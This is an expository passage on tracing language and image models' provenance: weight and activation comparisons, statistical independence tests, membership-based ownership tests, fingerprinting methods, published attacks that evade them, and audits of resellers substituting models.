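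This test depends on the order of the model's internal units, which is arbitrary. In a simplified layer, unit j multiplies the input x by its input weights uⱼ, applies a fixed function σ, and multiplies the result by its output weights dⱼ. The layer's output is

y = Σⱼ dⱼ σ(uⱼ · x).

Shuffling a model's units, along with each unit's input and output weights, doesn't change the model's answers, because the units' contributions are summed and the order of a sum doesn't matter. But the two models' lists of weights no longer line up, so their similarity falls to about zero.

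HuRef instead compares products of weight matrices in which the order cancels out. One of them is E Qᵀ K Eᵀ, where E holds the numbers that represent each token, and Q and K help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. If someone reorders the columns of E with a permutation matrix P, they have to reorder Q and K in the same way to keep the model working. The product becomes

(EP)(QP)ᵀ(KP)(EP)ᵀ = E Qᵀ K Eᵀ,

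because P times its transpose is the identity matrix. Zeng and colleagues defined three such invariants. Publishing them could leak information about the model, so HuRef converts them into a picture that people can compare by eye. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the owner generated the picture honestly.

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested HuRef's invariants on models derived from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The similarity stayed above 0.99 after fine-tuning on up to 1.8 billion tokens. It fell to 0.26 for Code Llama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training, and to 0.23 for Llemma, which had 700 billion.

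A score of 0.23 could still point to a shared origin, although Zhang and colleagues took these low scores as a sign that the method was failing. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculated the invariants for three models unrelated to Llama 2 and got lower values, between −0.01 and 0.13. However, the two studies may not have calculated the scores in quite the same way.

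Deliberate disguise is a more serious problem. Zhu and colleagues altered the weights of Llama 2 and two of its fine-tuned versions without changing any output. Before this, the fine-tuned versions scored between 0.99 and 1. Afterwards, all three models scored between 0.03 and 0.16, much like the unrelated models.

In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) proposed a comparison that also withstands this kind of rewriting. It describes each layer by how that layer relates tokens to one another, using only tokens the models share, so the models can differ in size and vocabulary. It then measures the angle between the two models' layers, which is 0 for identical models and close to π/2 (about 1.571) for unrelated ones. Rewriting the weights of two models in ways that preserved their outputs changed the angle by less than 0.00001.

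The angle was typically 0.14 for fine-tuned models and 0.15 for merged ones. It rose to 1.44 after long continued pretraining. For two models that their developers had pruned and then trained on a larger model's outputs, it was 1.565, almost the same as for unrelated models. Ritch did not test the method against an attacker and warns that an attacker might be able to hide a model's origin.

Using Spanner to compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another would cost 30 dollars and take about 17 hours, not counting download time. Ritch used it to check 101 models on Hugging Face against their listed parents. Two appeared unrelated to their listed parent, and several others were closer to a different model. Ritch concludes only that the weights fail to confirm these labels, not that the labels are wrong.

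### Comparing activations

A model's activations are the numbers its units produce while it processes a text. REEF gives two models the same prompts and compares their activations instead of their weights. Let X be a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each unit of the first model, and Y the same for the second. After subtracting the average of each column, REEF computes K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K or L measures how similarly one model responded to two prompts. The score, known as centred kernel alignment, is

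CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) · tr(L²)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. K compares prompts with prompts, so the order of the units has no effect on it, and the two models can have different numbers of units.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests of REEF, models derived from Llama 2 had an average similarity of 0.96 to the original, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. Llemma scored 0.996 despite 700 billion tokens of extra training, and heavily pruned models scored at least 0.93. Shuffling a model's units left the score at exactly 1. Fine-tuning a model specifically to escape detection ruined the model.

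Later tests were much less favourable for REEF. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to 14 models from seven families, using the same number of prompts and the same layer as Zhang and colleagues. Unrelated pairs had an average similarity of 0.72, and all of them exceeded 0.5. Related pairs averaged 0.84, and the two groups' scores overlapped.

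Part of the problem is statistical. When each activation has many more numbers than there are prompts, even random activations produce nearly the same K and L, because long random lists are almost always close to perpendicular. For two tables of random numbers with n prompts and d units, the expected score is approximately

d / (d + n).

With 200 prompts and 8,192 units, the value is 0.976, exactly what Tang and colleagues measured on random data. A corrected formula reduced it to 0.001.

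Even after the correction, the method did not reliably separate related models from unrelated ones. Unrelated models still averaged 0.65 and related ones 0.80. One small Qwen model was more similar to an unrelated larger one (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). When the researchers replaced the weights of seven unrelated models with random numbers, the average corrected similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Much of the resemblance between unrelated models therefore comes from training, probably because models that learn from similar text represent it in similar ways.

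Tang and colleagues propose comparing models by how much each layer changes the activations, rather than by the activations themselves. They report that this distinguishes related from unrelated models better and still works after fine-tuning, pruning, merging and attacks designed to defeat it.

Ritch's comparison had a similar result. It used 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs and measured how many related pairs each method found when it could wrongly match at most 1 per cent of the unrelated ones. REEF found 30 per cent, HuRef 87 per cent and Spanner 97 per cent. AWM, another method that compares weights, found them all, but its developers had chosen the pairs. Even one false match among the 90 unrelated pairs would exceed the 1 per cent limit, so a single unusual pair can change a method's result considerably.

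### Calculating the odds of a coincidence

To interpret a similarity score, a court needs to know how often two unrelated models would score as high. Zhu and colleagues calculate this directly as a p-value, the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the two models were independent, meaning that each started from its own random weights.

The calculation uses the same freedom to reorder units that defeats the simplest test, and it works as follows:

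1. Before training, the units in a layer are random draws from one distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely.
2. Ordinary training treats all units alike. If θ is the set of starting weights, A is the training process and π is a shuffle of the units, then A(π(θ)) = π(A(θ)), so shuffling before training gives the same model as shuffling after it.
3. A shuffled copy of the finished model is therefore just as likely a product of training as the model itself.
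4. The examiner makes T shuffled copies and compares each of them, and the original, with the suspect model. If the suspect is independent, the original has no reason to resemble it more than the copies do, and its rank among the T + 1 models is random.

Leaving aside ties, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

With 99 copies, the smallest possible value is 0.01. The examiner doesn't need to retrain anything or know what data either model was trained on.

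A small p-value is convincing because a layer's units can be arranged in so many orders. Even ten units have 3.6 million possible orders, so two independent models would have their units in matching order about once in 3.6 million cases. A fine-tuned copy keeps the order of the original model.

Making enough copies to reach very small p-values would take too long, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. It pairs each unit of one model with a similar unit of the other, and checks whether the pairs follow the original numbering. If unit i of the first model pairs with unit π(i) of the second, and the layer has h units, the agreement is

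r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical order and close to 0 for a random one. A standard formula turns r into a p-value for the layer. Because the units in each layer can be shuffled separately, the p-values of different layers are independent, and the examiner can combine them. Thirty-two layers with a p-value of 0.01 each would give a combined value of about 3 × 10⁻³¹.

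The guarantee requires assumptions about only one of the two models. A developer who knows that their own training treated all units alike can trust a small p-value without relying on any claims from the suspect model's developer. An unusual training method, such as one that gives each unit a different learning rate based on its position, would invalidate the guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The shortcut identified all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). These included pairs with Llemma, whose extra training amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's. Comparing the models' outputs was much less reliable. Code Llama derives from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models did.

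The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. None of the tests, run at four stages of training, indicated a relationship. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among so many. The test therefore detects inherited weights rather than similarities that come from using the same data and training method.

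A tiny p-value doesn't show which model derives from the other. Two models that descend separately from a third also produce one, so the examiner needs release dates or training records to establish the direction.

### When somebody shuffles the units on purpose

A thief who shuffles the units after fine-tuning destroys the order the test relies on. On Zhu and colleagues' disguised models, the p-values rose to between 0.24 and 0.86, which would suggest that the models were independent.

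The researchers therefore designed a second test that doesn't use the original order. In many language models, each unit has two sets of input weights, one that carries a signal and one that acts as a gate on it. A thief can reorder the units without changing the model's output, but can't separate a unit's two sets of weights without changing it. The test pairs up the units of the two models twice, once by their gate weights and once by their signal weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. They agree if one model derives from the other, however the thief has shuffled the units, but only by chance if the models are unrelated.

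This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. Every related pair, including the disguised ones, again gave a result too small for the computer to represent. To imitate a more determined thief, the researchers replaced one layer at a time with one trained from scratch to do the same job. Even on the replaced layer, the result never rose above 10⁻²⁶. They didn't replace all the layers at once, which would cost the thief much more.

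The second test can also compare individual layers, which makes it useful for pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test traced all 28 blocks (groups of layers) in the 3B model to particular blocks in the 8B model. It also traced 13 of the 16 blocks in Llama 3.2 1B, which Spanner had classed as unrelated to its parent.

The table summarises how the three approaches respond to different changes. The first two columns of results give similarity scores, where 1 is identical.

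| Change to the model | HuRef's invariants | REEF | Independence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on up to 1.8 billion tokens | 0.99 or more | 0.99 or more | Detected |
| Further training on 500–700 billion tokens | 0.23–0.26 | 0.99 or more | Detected |
| Pruning to a smaller architecture | 0.35–0.61 | 0.93 or more | Second test traced most blocks |
| Merging weights with other models | 0.99 or more | 0.94–0.96 | Not tested |
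| Disguise that preserves all outputs | 0.03–0.16 | 1.00 (shuffling only) | First test fails, second detects |
| None, but the models are unrelated | −0.01 to 0.13 | Average 0.24 or 0.72, depending on the study | Spread between 0 and 1 |

Zhang and colleagues report that HuRef's invariants fail when someone shuffles a model's units, although the invariants were designed to withstand shuffling. In their tests, Llama 2 scored only 0.19, but two other models scored 0.98 and 0.99, so the failure may lie in how they calculated the score for Llama 2.

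All these tests require the suspect model's weights. An owner who can only query a hosted model has to rely on its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), for example, presents an independence test for this case, based on the order of the training data used for the owner's model.

### Testing a diffusion model with private training images

For image generators, *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that diffusion models reconstruct their training images slightly better than other images. An owner can keep part of the training set secret and later check whether a suspect model reconstructs those images unusually well.

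The examiner adds noise to a secret picture x, has the suspect model estimate the original as x̂, and measures the average squared difference between x and x̂. They repeat this at 50 noise levels and take the 25th percentile of the errors as the picture's score. A neural network trained on similar pictures that the owner never used estimates the threshold that only 1 in 1,000 unused pictures would score below. Any secret picture that scores below this threshold counts as a hit.

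With 5,000 secret pictures, a model not derived from the owner's should produce about five hits. The method requires a p-value below one in a million, which takes at least 20 hits. The owner's model recognised about 75 per cent of the pictures it was trained on, which would mean nearly 3,800 hits.

The owner's model must also reconstruct the secret pictures much better than public models do. This supports the owner's claim to have trained on them, but the accusation against the suspect depends entirely on the number of hits.

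The large margin helps the test survive changes to a stolen model. After two kinds of fine-tuning and two levels of random noise in the weights, the share of recognised pictures stayed between 74 and 80 per cent. But both fine-tuning attacks were short, so the results don't show what months of further training would do.

The margin also makes the test sensitive to errors in the threshold. If unused pictures fell below it five times in 1,000 instead of once, an unrelated model would produce about 25 hits, and the test would usually flag it wrongly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the p-value is valid only if the threshold has the intended error rate.

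The test also assumes that the examiner has full access to both models, that the thief doesn't know which pictures are secret, and that nobody else has trained on them. Photographs from the public web would be a poor choice, because another developer could have collected the same ones. Unlike Zhu and colleagues' test, this one requires the owner to have prepared in advance, or at least to have kept reliable records of the model's training data.

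### What public disputes have turned on

The leaked model miqu-1-70b was a real case with a known answer, because the French company Mistral had confirmed that the model was its own. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B and got a p-value too small to represent. As controls, they compared Llama 2 with two other models of the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, and got p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. The test showed that miqu derived from Llama 2, but it could not have shown that Mistral had made it, which was known from the company's confirmation.

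A shared skill provided the evidence that Llama3-V derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models could read ancient characters from a collection of Chinese bamboo slips, which MiniCPM's developers had taught their model using unreleased data. Like Jiang and colleagues' secret pictures, an unusual skill learned from private data is persuasive evidence because an independent developer would have had no way to teach it. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised, and the model was taken down.

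The next dispute depended on a much weaker measurement. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that the test relies on this pattern of variation staying very stable during further training. HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

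Huawei denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model. Defenders of Pangu objected that the same measurement gave high values for other models with no known connection. The exchange did not settle whether Pangu derives from the other company's model.

Unlike a direct comparison of weights, this measurement isn't affected by shuffling the units, because shuffling doesn't change how widely the weights vary. For the same reason, an examiner can't use shuffled copies to calculate a p-value. The measurement also reduces each matrix to a single number. If that number tends to rise or fall steadily through the layers of most models, two unrelated models will be strongly correlated. Only a large set of unrelated models, preferably with similar designs, could show how unusual a correlation of 0.927 is.

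A lack of suitable controls undermined a claim in January 2026 that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, who made the claim, relied mainly on a cosine similarity close to 1 between the two models' normalisation weights, which rescale the signals that pass between layers.

These weights are a poor choice for cosine similarity because they are mostly positive and often close to one another. For two unrelated lists of numbers with the same average μ and standard deviation s, the expected similarity is about

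μ² / (μ² + s²).

If the average is 1 and the standard deviation 0.2, that is 0.96. Shuffling one of the lists would barely change the result, which shows that it doesn't depend on any correspondence between particular weights.

Upstage denied the claim and presented its training records at a public session. Other developers found similarly high values when they compared Solar Open with an unrelated model from Microsoft. The accuser apologised for going public without enough checking. The accusation appears to have been an honest mistake, but some methods also let people deliberately fabricate ownership claims.

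### Distillation leaves no weights to compare

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model (the student) as independent of the model it imitates (the teacher), because the student starts from its own random weights. Their tests are therefore correct when they find no evidence that the student derives from the teacher.

Other tests of weights give the same result. Ritch used Spanner to compare four students with their teachers, and the typical angle was 1.568, the same as for unrelated models. The students were much closer to the base models their developers had started from, at 0.48. Spanner can therefore identify the base model a student's weights came from, but not the teacher whose answers it learned from.

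Jiang and colleagues also tested their method on distillation. They trained a new model from scratch on 50,000 pictures generated by the owner's model. The new model recognised none of the secret pictures at the chosen threshold, and its scores separated them from unused pictures no better than guessing. The secret pictures themselves were not in its training data.

REEF compares what happens inside the models instead of their weights, so it might detect distillation when no weights were copied, but its scores may not distinguish distilled models from unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on FuseLLM, which combines Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT through their outputs. A direct comparison of weights gave a similarity of almost 1 with Llama 2 and close to 0 with the other two, so only Llama 2 seems to have contributed weights. REEF gave OpenLLaMA and MPT scores of 0.67 and 0.62, which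 Zhang and colleagues counted as successful identifications, but unrelated models averaged 0.72 in Tang and colleagues' tests.

The same study reports three scores between 0.93 and 0.999 for the sources of a similar model, FuseChat. They match, to four decimal places, those it reports for three pruned versions of Llama 2, which suggests a copying error.

Comparing the models' answers doesn't necessarily reveal distillation either. Ritch also used PhyloLM, which measures how differently two models continue the same prompts. For seven students, the typical distance to the teacher was 0.99, compared with 0.80 between the teacher and the student's base model, which had not learned from that teacher. By this measure, distillation had not made the students more like their teachers, though the figures are very uncertain with only seven cases. Unrelated models from the same laboratory were about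 as close to each other as the base models were to the teachers, at 0.78.

A provider can prepare for distillation by watermarking its model's text, which makes certain words slightly more likely to appear. A student model trained on enough of this text may also use those words more often, and the provider can check the student's answers for this pattern. The signal will probably be weaker than in the original text, but the provider can make up for this by collecting more answers.

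In the earlier example of a text watermark, 400 free word choices were enough for a confident result. If a student model inherited only a tenth of the preference, it would agree with the key 51 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the provider would need 40,000 choices to be equally confident. A single essay has far too few, but someone who can question the student model repeatedly could collect that many.

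The student's developer can weaken the signal further by fine-tuning the student. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that models can learn to produce watermarked text, but that the learned watermark doesn't survive later fine-tuning well. Fingerprints such as IrisFP are also meant to survive distillation, but this requires the student to learn the teacher's unusual answers from training data that may never have included the owner's secret queries.

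The main accusations of 2026 relied instead on evidence from account activity. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request details and other signs of shared infrastructure. The same month, OpenAI told US lawmakers that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions.

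A provider can use such records to detect distillation while it is happening, without access to the student's weights or answers. Outsiders can't easily check the records, because only the provider has them and publishing them in full would expose its customers and detection methods. The records also show only that someone collected the teacher's answers. Linking those answers to a particular finished model requires either its developer's training records or a signal that survives in the model itself.

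## Can a hosted model be recognised from its answers?

An owner who can only send prompts to a service can often recognise a copy of their model if nobody is trying to hide it, but a host who expects the test can usually defeat it. In the broadest set of attacks so far, the host knew how each fingerprinting method worked but not the owner's secrets. The attacks made at least 94 per cent of the owner's questions fail for nine of ten methods, and left the model almost as useful as before.

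Customers may also want to know whether a reseller is running the model they paid for. Two audits in 2026 tested reseller listings, each of which is one model offered by one reseller. One audit flagged 11 of 24 listings and the other flagged 7 of 28. But many such tests also flag some honest services.

### Questions with telling answers

Answers reveal less about a model than its weights do. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, point out that a model passes its signals through functions that discard information. A function that turns every negative number into zero, for example, gives the same output for −1 and −5, so the output doesn't show which weight produced it. Their method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a question without changing its meaning and measures how much the answer changes. For a single unit with input x, weight w and output y = f(wx + b), the rate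 of change is

dy/dx = w · f′(wx + b),

which contains the weight as a direct factor. Shao and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this rate carries more information about w than the output does. But a service returns only text, so the owner has to estimate the rate from a limited number of questions.

Most methods for proving ownership rely instead on a few questions that the owner's model answers in an unusual way. Intrinsic fingerprints use quirks the model already has, and software searches for questions that expose them. TRAP looks for a string of characters that, when added to a request for a random number, makes the model return a number the owner has chosen. ProFLingo looks for a string that makes the model get a simple fact wrong, such as where the sun rises. RoFL starts with a random string and records the model's answer. It then adjusts the string until the model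 and several modified versions all give that answer, which makes the fingerprint more likely to survive fine-tuning.

Intrinsic fingerprints don't alter the weights, so they don't harm the model, and an owner can still create them after releasing it. Their drawback is that the questions they rely on usually look like gibberish.

To embed a fingerprint, the owner trains the model to give secret answers before releasing it. Instructional Fingerprinting uses jumbled characters presented as a message to decrypt, and the model learns a fixed reply. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) introduced Perinucleus, which uses ordinary questions with plausible but uncommon answers. The owner ranks the possible first tokens of the model's answer by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80 per cent, and picks one of the next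 three at random. For a question about Germany's official language, the secret answer might be "Deutsch" instead of "German". The original model already gave such an answer some probability, so learning it damages the model less than learning a random word.

A topic-limited watermark needs no fixed answers. The owner trains the model to watermark its text only when a prompt concerns a chosen topic, such as medicine, or is in a chosen language. The owner then asks many such questions and tests all the answers together, because a faint watermark is easier to detect in more text. Suppose 25 per cent of the tokens in unmarked text fit the owner's key by chance, compared with 26 per cent in the marked answers. This difference is only 0.3 standard deviations in one 200-token answer, but 10 in a thousand such answers.

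### How many matches are enough?

Suppose that an owner has 16 secret questions and accuses a host if the suspect model gives at least 8 of the expected answers. If an unrelated model gives each expected answer with a probability of 0.1, the probability of a false accusation is

P(matches ≥ 8) = Σₖ C(16, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁶⁻ᵏ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵, for k from 8 to 16,

or about 6 in 100,000. The test would almost never miss a copy that gives each answer with a probability of 0.9. But if a hostile host lets each fingerprint through with a probability of only 0.3, the chance of detection falls to about 7 per cent.

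These figures assume that each question succeeds or fails independently. But unrelated models that learned from similar text may share several answers, and a host who can stop one fingerprint can probably stop others of the same kind. In the extreme case where all 16 succeed or fail together, the chance of a false accusation would be 10 per cent.

Lowering the threshold to 4 matches would raise the chance of detecting the hostile host to 75 per cent, but it would also raise the chance of a false accusation to about 7 per cent. Using more surprising answers would work better. If an unrelated model gave each expected answer only once in 1,000 times, the owner could require only 3 matches. The chance of a false accusation would then be less than one in a million, and the test would detect the same hostile host about 90 per cent of the time.

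Asking more questions also helps. With 160 questions and a threshold of 33, the original test would detect the hostile host more than 99 per cent of the time, with about the same risk of a false accusation as before. But adding questions doesn't help if the host blocks every fingerprint.

### A host who controls the questions and the answers

Nasery and colleagues tested how many fingerprints a hostile host could block. They attacked ten fingerprinting methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model carried 16 or 128 fingerprints. They assumed the host had the weights and controlled both the questions sent to the model and the answers it returned, but had no other model of equal quality, since someone who did would have little reason to steal one.

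The researchers counted the questions that failed to produce a match. They also measured the model's accuracy on four tests, covering instruction-following, mathematics, advanced science and factual recall, both with and without an attack.

An owner can make evasion harder by matching answers more leniently. The strictest check requires the reply to begin with the expected text. More leniently, the owner can accept that text anywhere in the reply, look for a keyword, or ask the question in several wordings and accept a match on any of them. The table gives the headline results and those for the more lenient checks. A dash means the researchers gave no separate figure.

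| Method | Headline evasion | Evasion with more lenient matching | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| ImF | 100% | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | About 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Very little |
| MergePrint | 100% | – | None |
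| ProFLingo | 100% | – | None |
| RoFL | 100% | – | None |
| Topic-limited watermark | 65% | – | About 8% |

Nasery and colleagues traced these failures to four weaknesses:

- The check depends on the model reproducing a memorised answer.
- The model is unusually confident when it gives a fingerprint answer.
- The questions don't look like ones that ordinary users would ask.
- The fingerprint answers share statistical patterns.

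An owner can sometimes identify a model despite a high evasion rate. EditMF teaches a model invented facts, such as the name of the main character in a novel that doesn't exist. When the owner asked about each fact in four wordings, about 30 per cent of the fingerprints on the Llama model survived, as in the worked example. An unrelated model would hardly ever guess an invented name, so a few matches out of 16 could be convincing.

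The same is true of the topic-limited watermark, whose 65 per cent is a rate per question. In the other 35 per cent of answers, the watermark was still at a strength that unmarked text would reach less than 1 per cent of the time. An owner who asked 100 questions would find about 35 such answers, compared with about one from an unrelated model. But Nasery and colleagues warn that repeated questions could reveal the topic to the host, who could then block it. They still consider this method more secure than those that rely on memorised answers.

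Nasery and colleagues did not test their attacks on models that reason at length before answering or use tools, or on fingerprints that an examiner checks in the weights. They also left out black-box methods that lack these four weaknesses, such as one that compares the statistical ranking of a service's outputs with a reference model's. TRAP was not among the ten methods they tested, although its questions come from the same kind of search as ProFLingo's and RoFL's.

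### A host who combines several models

Some hosts do have other good models. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a host who combines three models into one service and knows neither the fingerprints nor what kind of question triggers them. The researchers embedded three types of fingerprint: Instructional Fingerprinting, ImF, and Chain & Hash, which uses cryptography to guard against false ownership claims. They tested six main models, each combined with the same two helper models.

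One of the two attacks stopped every fingerprint in every combination. The other stopped an average of 98 per cent of Instructional Fingerprinting answers, 100 per cent of Chain & Hash answers and 78 per cent of ImF answers. Its lowest rate was 50 per cent, for ImF on Llama 2 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints. Keeping the fingerprinting method secret would therefore have given the owner little protection.

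Under the more successful attack, the combined service was at least as accurate as the best of its three models, but the host has to pay to run all three. The models in the tests were all of similar size. Fu and colleagues didn't test a stolen model that was much better than the other two, though such a model would be the most worth stealing. Combining it with weaker models might lower quality more.

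### Adding more fingerprints

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues used Perinucleus to embed 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss of accuracy. An owner needs many fingerprints because each test can reveal a question to the host, who can then block it. An owner who licenses the model to several companies may also want different fingerprints in each copy.

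They also give an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If each answer is a random choice from k candidates, another model can guess it with a probability of at most 1/k. With M questions and a threshold of m matches, where m is more than M/k, the false-positive rate is at most

exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²].

With 1,024 questions and three candidates for each, an owner who wants a false-positive rate of at most one in 1,000 would need 401 matches. This rule is very cautious because it allows for an unrelated model that matches a third of the answers by chance, whereas the original model gave the chosen answers a probability of only 1.4 per cent on average.

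Such a cautious rule can miss real copies. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) applied it to three models after ordinary changes, and Perinucleus failed in 17 of 18 fine-tuning tests. A copy that still gave 300 of the 1,024 answers would have failed too, although an unrelated model would probably give far fewer. So the result reflects the threshold as well as what the models had forgotten.

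Perinucleus's developers tested it against changes to the prompt and against hosts who compared their copies to find the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues, a group that includes three of those developers, later showed that a host who knew the method could stop the model from giving any of its fingerprint answers. These later tests used at most 128 fingerprints per model, but adding thousands more of the same kind wouldn't help if the host could stop them all.

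### Keeping part of the fingerprint outside the model

A thief who has a model's weights also has any fingerprint stored in them. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the secret outside the weights. A trusted authority generates a secret key and uses it to build an encoder, a small neural network that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version.

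To test a suspect service, a judge sends it scrambled text and measures how closely the reply resembles the original. The reply doesn't have to match exactly, and an error-correcting code can repair some changes to it. The judge uses new text for each dispute, so a host can't prepare by learning the text from an earlier one.

Xiong and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate for their fingerprint on 12 language models. The fingerprint still worked after fine-tuning, attempts to make the model forget an exposed question and answer, and changes to the replies such as deleted words and paraphrases. Two earlier methods, including Instructional Fingerprinting, often failed when the host tried to remove the fingerprint or altered the replies.

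In the tests that Xiong and colleagues describe as adaptive, an attacker tried to guess the key. Neither a random key nor one that differed from the real key by a single character triggered the fingerprint. This is evidence that outsiders can't easily produce valid questions, but it doesn't show whether the fingerprint would survive a hostile host trying to suppress it.

The scrambled questions are strings of letters and digits instead of natural language, so iSeal appears to have one of the four weaknesses that Nasery and colleagues identified. The main tests did not include a host who refuses unusual questions, so the 100 per cent figure does not apply to that case. The fingerprint reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on a set of language tests from 64 to 55 per cent, but three other models lost only one to three percentage points.

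Findings on Instructional Fingerprinting also conflict. Xiong and colleagues found that the fingerprint always survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, but Gloaguen and colleagues detected it in at most one of five checks after fine-tuning on the same data. This may be because Gloaguen and colleagues had adapted the method for chat models, whereas Xiong and colleagues mostly used models without chat training.

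### Spreading the signal over a thousand answers

Gloaguen and colleagues developed a later version of the topic-limited watermark that Nasery and colleagues attacked. It marks a model's answers to prompts in French. To check for it, the owner asks the model 1,000 questions, which would cost about 20 cents at GPT-5's prices, and combines all the answers into one test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

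The test detected the watermark every time in three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. It worked under all 25 ordinary conditions tested, including fine-tuning, pruning, lower precision, new instructions from the host, and translation of the questions or answers into Chinese and back.

They also tried five attacks by a host who knew something about the defence: two kinds of fine-tuning on French conversations, two ways of making the model answer in English, and rewriting the answers with a tool designed to remove this type of watermark. All five failed. The rewriting tool greatly weakened the signal in each answer, but the owner could still detect it after about 50 questions.

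This is stronger evidence of robustness than iSeal's tests provide, but the five attacks did not include the one that Nasery and colleagues had used on the earlier version. The tests also covered only hosts that keep answering French prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that a host who discovered the language could prevent detection by blocking it, though this would turn away French-speaking customers. An unusual topic would be harder to discover, but a host who did discover it could block it and lose fewer customers.

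The watermark also seems to make French answers worse. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, gave the 8-billion-parameter model's French answers an average score of 6.9 out of 10 without the watermark and 4.8 with it. Accuracy on a French test hardly changed, so the watermark seems to harm the model's writing more than its knowledge. A weaker watermark would do less harm, but recognising the model would take more questions.

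### Which model is a service really running?

A customer who pays a reseller for one model may receive answers from a cheaper one. Checking for this differs from proving ownership because the customer's test should detect even a switch to a closely related model, while an owner's fingerprint should survive fine-tuning. The test should also ignore harmless differences, such as instructions the reseller adds to each prompt. A dishonest reseller wants the substitute to pass as the advertised model, so the problem is forgery rather than evasion.

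In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to models that are expensive or unavailable in some countries. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, so a reseller that substitutes a different model could affect published results as well as individual customers. They tested eight models at each of three services using LLMmap, which compares a model's answers to a set of questions with those of known models.

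Eleven of the 24 listings failed the test. Two listings for GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model, and one for GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B. Another three listings matched the advertised model, but their answers differed unusually widely from those of the official service.

In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A reseller would have little reason to make that switch, so these four may be test errors rather than cheating.

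Zhang and colleagues estimated LLMmap's error rates by setting up three honest services and three that secretly used a different model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutions 5 per cent of the time. With a 3 per cent false alarm rate, testing 24 honest listings would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate of false alarms. They tested five methods on genuine models, first with matching settings and then with ordinary variations in the instructions, the randomness of the answers and any added documents. The last column shows how many real substitutions each method caught under the varied settings.

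| Method | False alarms, matching settings | False alarms, varied settings | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 1 of 16 | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

If LLMmap wrongly flags 5 of 16 genuine models, it would flag seven or eight of 24 honest listings, not far below the 11 (45.83 per cent) that Zhang and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues developed KBF and had to adapt the other methods, so their comparison may favour KBF. But it shows that the 45.83 per cent can't simply be read as the share of dishonest listings.

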